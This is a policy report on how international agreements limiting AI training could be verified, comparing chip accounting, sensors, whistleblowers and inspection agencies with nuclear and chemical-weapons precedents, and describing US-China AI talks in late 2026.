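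Inspectors will find it harder to recognise a falsely reported interval of training than to pick an interval to check. Repeating the same training does not always give exactly the same numbers, because of small rounding differences, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance. A cheat could design data or code to stay within that tolerance without doing the declared work. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the unsolved research problems. Inspectors could check inference in a similar way by re-running a sample of users' requests, but the company would have to store those requests, many of which are private.

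### Measuring what is left over

An honest account of one training run does not rule out another on the same chips. The RAND proposal therefore includes *compute accounting*:

**unexplained computing = total computing done by the chips − computing needed for the declared work**

Power meters and other sensors outside the chips would help inspectors estimate the total. Inspectors would also become suspicious if the declared work ran unusually slowly, used too much power, or drew power in the wrong pattern.

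This is material accountancy again, with the same problem of measurement error that inspectors face at bulk plants such as Rokkasho. Counting chips avoids that problem, but measuring how much computation they perform does not. On the previous section's assumptions about speed and use, 100,000 chips perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors can estimate this only to within 2 per cent, the error could reach about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is six times the limit in MIRI's draft and equal to the output of 2,000 chips. At a site with a million chips, the same percentage error would equal the output of 20,000.

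The company would also control some of the error. If its software keeps the chips busy 40 per cent of the time but the company declares 38 per cent, the declared work finishes in 95 per cent of the stated time. That leaves 5 per cent of the data centre's capacity free for other work. To catch this, inspectors would need their own estimate of how efficiently a particular job can run on particular chips.

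Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors suit agreements in which a small undeclared share of computing does not matter much. But because algorithms keep improving, a job small enough to hide within the measurement error would produce a more capable model every year. They doubt that any system could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They think verification should focus on the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. This aim is reasonable but more modest than that of MIRI's draft, which is meant to prevent dangerous models permanently.

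*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a cheaper check, in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that a chip is busy with other work. The check protects secrets because the auditor learns nothing about the content of that work, but this also means the auditor cannot tell from one late answer whether the work is forbidden.

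### Telling training from inference

If an agreement restricted large training runs but not inference, inspectors might only need to tell the two apart. Training typically keeps many chips working in sync for weeks, while inference rises and falls with customer demand during the day. Power readings may be enough to distinguish them, according to Baker and colleagues, but the readings are too coarse to show which model someone is training or running.

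The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear, because developers now train models partly by having them produce many answers, which is inference, and rewarding the good ones.

Inspectors could instead limit the speed of network links between groups of servers. Servers that train one model together usually have to exchange huge amounts of data, so slow links would hinder a large training run and have less effect on most inference. The limit would work only until developers learned to train well over slow links, which Harack and colleagues assume they will.

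### Six layers and how ready they are

For more detail, inspectors would need devices closer to the chips. Network taps could record a random sample of the data passing between servers, and inspectors could compare it with the traffic they would expect from the declared work. But they could read the traffic only if the company left it unencrypted or shared the key. To record everything that passes between individual chips, engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced and secret parts of the hardware.

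Chips could also produce records of their own work. *Secure boot* allows a chip to start only with approved software, and that software could sign a certificate for each job. *Confidential computing* lets two parties run an agreed program on private data so that each sees only the result. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined.

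Baker and colleagues arrange all these methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle cover all four claims, so a second layer would back up the first.

| Layer | What it provides | Readiness in July 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code and data a chip has run | Exists in part, probably not secure against a state | Insecure chips may need replacing |
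| Network taps | Samples of traffic between servers or chips | Needs development | The best version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs | An estimate of total computing, and a test of declared work | Needs development | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Little preparation needed | A small, loyal team may keep a secret |
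| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Little preparation needed | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepts and hacking | Already in use | Other states cannot easily check it |

The chip features look strongest in theory, but their security record is poor. A graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Governments also could not easily confirm that a replacement chip was what its maker claimed, because inspecting the full structure of a finished advanced chip destroys it.

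External devices avoid that cost, but a precise system might need one for every chip, which means making and installing millions of them. Inspectors who accepted larger errors could use one per server rack.

Harack and colleagues estimate that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They think new features would take several years to reach enough chips, but engineers might design, build and install external devices in as little as several months.

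The lower figure seems optimistic. At Georges Besse II, a friendly operator and two experienced inspectorates took 12 years to go from first planning to using scales already in the plant. Governments that feared an AI disaster would presumably move faster, but they would also face an opponent looking for flaws. In 2025 the work had hardly begun. Baker and colleagues mention research grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of verification devices, and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

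The six layers also protect less against a government that stops cooperating than against a technical fault. A government that expelled the inspectors would end five of the layers at once, as Iran ended its extra monitoring in 2021, and leave only national intelligence.

### Model weights, user data and military work

The secrets in an AI data centre are easier to steal than those in a centrifuge hall. Anyone who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers it acquires in training, can run the model on other chips, whereas someone who has seen a centrifuge still has to build one. The same computers may also hold customers' messages or classified work.

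Inspectors in a cascade hall can follow the pipes without studying the centrifuges. This compromise is less useful in data centres, because many of the rules would concern the secret files themselves. For example, testing a model for dangerous abilities requires running it.

Harack and colleagues propose that the parties jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The company would send its encrypted files there, and the inspecting government would send its secret tests. A program both had approved would confirm that the files matched the earlier commitments, run the tests, and release only the result. In the RAND version, the inspecting side supplies and operates the computers, while the company's side controls the surrounding room, searches people as they leave, and blocks stray cables and radio signals, possibly with a large metal cage.

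The amount of information that leaves the building can be very small. A "pass" or "fail" is one bit, so a thousand such results would reveal almost nothing about model weights that fill a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. But when a result is ambiguous and an inspector wants to look further, every follow-up question releases more. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually investigate ambiguous results, because someone could erase their memory afterwards. They do not know when such systems would be reliable enough, and both governments would have to trust the AI inspector as well as the building.

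Military AI is even harder to verify. The 1971 safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for submarine fuel, and governments would probably want a similar exemption for military AI. But an exempt data centre with enough chips could train any model its owner wanted. Harack and colleagues want researchers to study data centres in containers, which inspectors would verify and monitor but the armed forces could move to undisclosed locations. They also advise governments to keep AI hardware away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can check the hardware without seeing the rest. They expect that even five years of effort would allow only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons.

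All these arrangements are weaker because models can be copied. A company could pass every check during training, and a thief or an employee could then run a copy of the model on a few chips elsewhere. Removing plutonium from a store causes a discrepancy in the accounts, but copying a file does not, because the original stays in place. Secure chips or network taps might confirm that the weights stay encrypted and that only approved chips can read them. These tools are among the least ready of the six layers, so for now an agreement could do more to control who trains a powerful model than who uses it afterwards.

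### Looking for undeclared data centres

A large hidden data centre needs a lot of electricity and gives off heat. If each chip uses about 1.4 kW, including its share of servers and cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 MW, which is hard to hide from anyone watching the power grid. But 80 chips need only about 0.1 MW, no more than an ordinary office building. Satellites and electricity records therefore work much better for the RAND threshold of thousands of chips than for MIRI's.

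Even for large sites, Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures as a supplement, because an owner could build underground, underwater, or inside what looks like another kind of plant. Hiding a site in these ways creates other risks of detection. Few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, for example, so hiring one would reveal the secret to people outside the project. Data centres also need many specialised parts besides chips, and inspectors could compare suppliers' records with the list of declared sites. Financial records might also help inspectors spot suspicious claims, such as $1 billion of computing spent on weather simulations.

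People who work on AI projects may be the best source of information about violations. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be about a 94 per cent chance that at least one would report it. For a carefully chosen team of 20, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Assuming independence overstates these chances, because a government that threatens one employee's family also frightens the others. Teams may also shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

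A whistleblower programme could improve the odds of detecting violations. Under the RAND proposal, employees could see parts of their employer's declaration in confidence, meet inspectors in person at regular intervals, and receive rewards for reporting violations. The meetings need to be regular because an employee who had to ask to see an inspector would attract attention.

Inspectors would still have to visit sites. They could compare a data centre with its plans during construction and look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. They could also inspect suspicious buildings elsewhere, but the hard part would be knowing where to go, as it was in Iraq. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

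Spreading training over many small sites would make visits less productive, because no single building would look important. Tracking chips from the factory and encouraging staff to report violations would still work, since the project would need just as many chips and probably more people. But if developers learned to train advanced models on thousands of ordinary consumer machines, inspections centred on AI chips would fail, and only the people involved could reveal the project.

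### The chemical weapons precedent

Nuclear safeguards are the best-known model for such inspections, but Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari prefer to start from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their proposal, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, came out of a research event that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026. They think a good model for an AI agency is the way industry is dealt with by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention with about 100 inspectors.

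Under the convention, a government that suspects another can demand a *challenge inspection*. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, governments historically don't use such powers when a great power backs the suspect. The IAEA's special inspections have a similar weakness, since the agency never requested one in Syria. Inspection rights that depend on someone making a public accusation will mostly go unused against the countries that matter most.

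Their answer is to make some inspections automatic. They propose three parts:

- A permanent network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with data that companies volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit the most important data centres routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member state asked.
- Unusual computing activity above an agreed level would trigger a challenge inspection without any government having to accuse another.

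The automatic trigger is the most useful idea here, but it would have to be set carefully. The enrichment monitors at Capenhurst gave so many false alarms that the operator lost confidence in them, and a jump in power use could come from a new steelworks rather than a data centre. The trigger would also only prompt an inspection, which a government can refuse even after the agency has followed every step, as North Korea did.

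Andersson Sundén and colleagues see three ways the comparison with older treaties fails. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Rules for AI would go out of date quickly, because AI abilities change over 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work. And IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million.

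Enrichment plants have the same ambiguity, so the point about civilian uses overstates the difference between nuclear technology and AI. A more important difference is that nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is and compare the result with a limit, but nobody has an equally clear measure of how dangerous a model is. The pay gap may be the most immediate of the three problems, because the companies being inspected would hire away the inspectors an agency had just trained.

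### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Belfield argues for an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would promote research and share benefits as well as carry out inspections. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The agency could therefore concentrate on five to ten large companies. It would begin by testing models and agreeing on standards, and try out data-centre inspections later. Only countries that followed its rules could import the most advanced chips.

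The threat of withholding supplies worked on America's nuclear customers in the 1960s, but it works less well on a country that can supply itself. According to AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, access to foreign chips will remain valuable to China for some time, but its government may still choose to use slower chips rather than accept foreign inspectors.

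The plan also assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that progress in AI will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computing. He concedes that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if companies learned to spread training over many sites.

Opponents of an "IAEA for AI" object to different things. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international agency and oppose giving the IAEA itself the extra work. Belfield also has a new agency in mind, so they disagree with him mainly over which institution to copy. In the 33 treaties they studied, agreements between two countries relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution almost half the time. They argue that hundreds of countries could not easily organise inspections of one another, and that governments would find it harder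 to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues in a second Uppsala group, gives reasons for caution. It scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. START I, a nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, scored highest, at 58.7, and the 2015 Iran deal scored 48.8. The Biological Weapons Convention covers weapons that can be extremely dangerous, but it has no negotiated verification system and scored only 18.8. On average, treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more than the others. For the cases that did not fit this pattern, the politics of the negotiations explained the score better than the danger of the weapon did.

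The scores depend on weights that the group chose, and they measure what a treaty allows, not how long it lasts. The Iran deal, for example, scored high but did not last. Still, the finding that treaties with many members tend to have weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons, counts against starting with a world agency. Wan and colleagues expect oversight of advanced AI to remain selective, with more reporting than deep access to models or training data.

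The American government rejects the idea altogether. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.)

Starting with two countries may also be more practical. Baker and colleagues point out that an outside body may take longer to set up and lacks a major power's intelligence services, though both sides may trust it more. The IAEA opened in 1957 but had no rules for fabrication plants until 1968. An AI agreement between the United States and China could start sooner, and each government could use its own inspectors. The agreement would eventually have to include other countries with large data centres, because a company could rent computing power there. Belfield's agency would then become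 more useful.

Private ownership complicates every version of these checks. Companies hold the models and most of the expertise, and one company may own a data centre that another uses. If inspectors find a forbidden training run, they have to work out whether the user, the owner or the government was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring data centre owners and governments to report violations themselves, so that a failure to report would be evidence of involvement. Nuclear agreements handle this more simply by making the government responsible for every plant on its territory.

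### Talks between Washington and Beijing

By early December 2026 the United States and China were talking about AI but had not agreed to any inspections. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) sets out the two governments' statements side by side, which are nearly identical except for Trump's preferred name for the technology.

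In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared methods would be useful groundwork, since inspectors cannot check whether a model is safe enough until governments agree on how to measure safety.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not start major military operations without human involvement. VOA reports that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be exceptionally hard, because chip counts and power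 readings would not show whether a commander was making the decisions or approving whatever the machine recommended.

The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the group's presidency. British prime minister Andy Burnham wants G20 countries to agree on an AI safety "pact" at the Manchester summit in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico article, reports that few people know what form the pact would take and that Burnham will probably begin with private talks.
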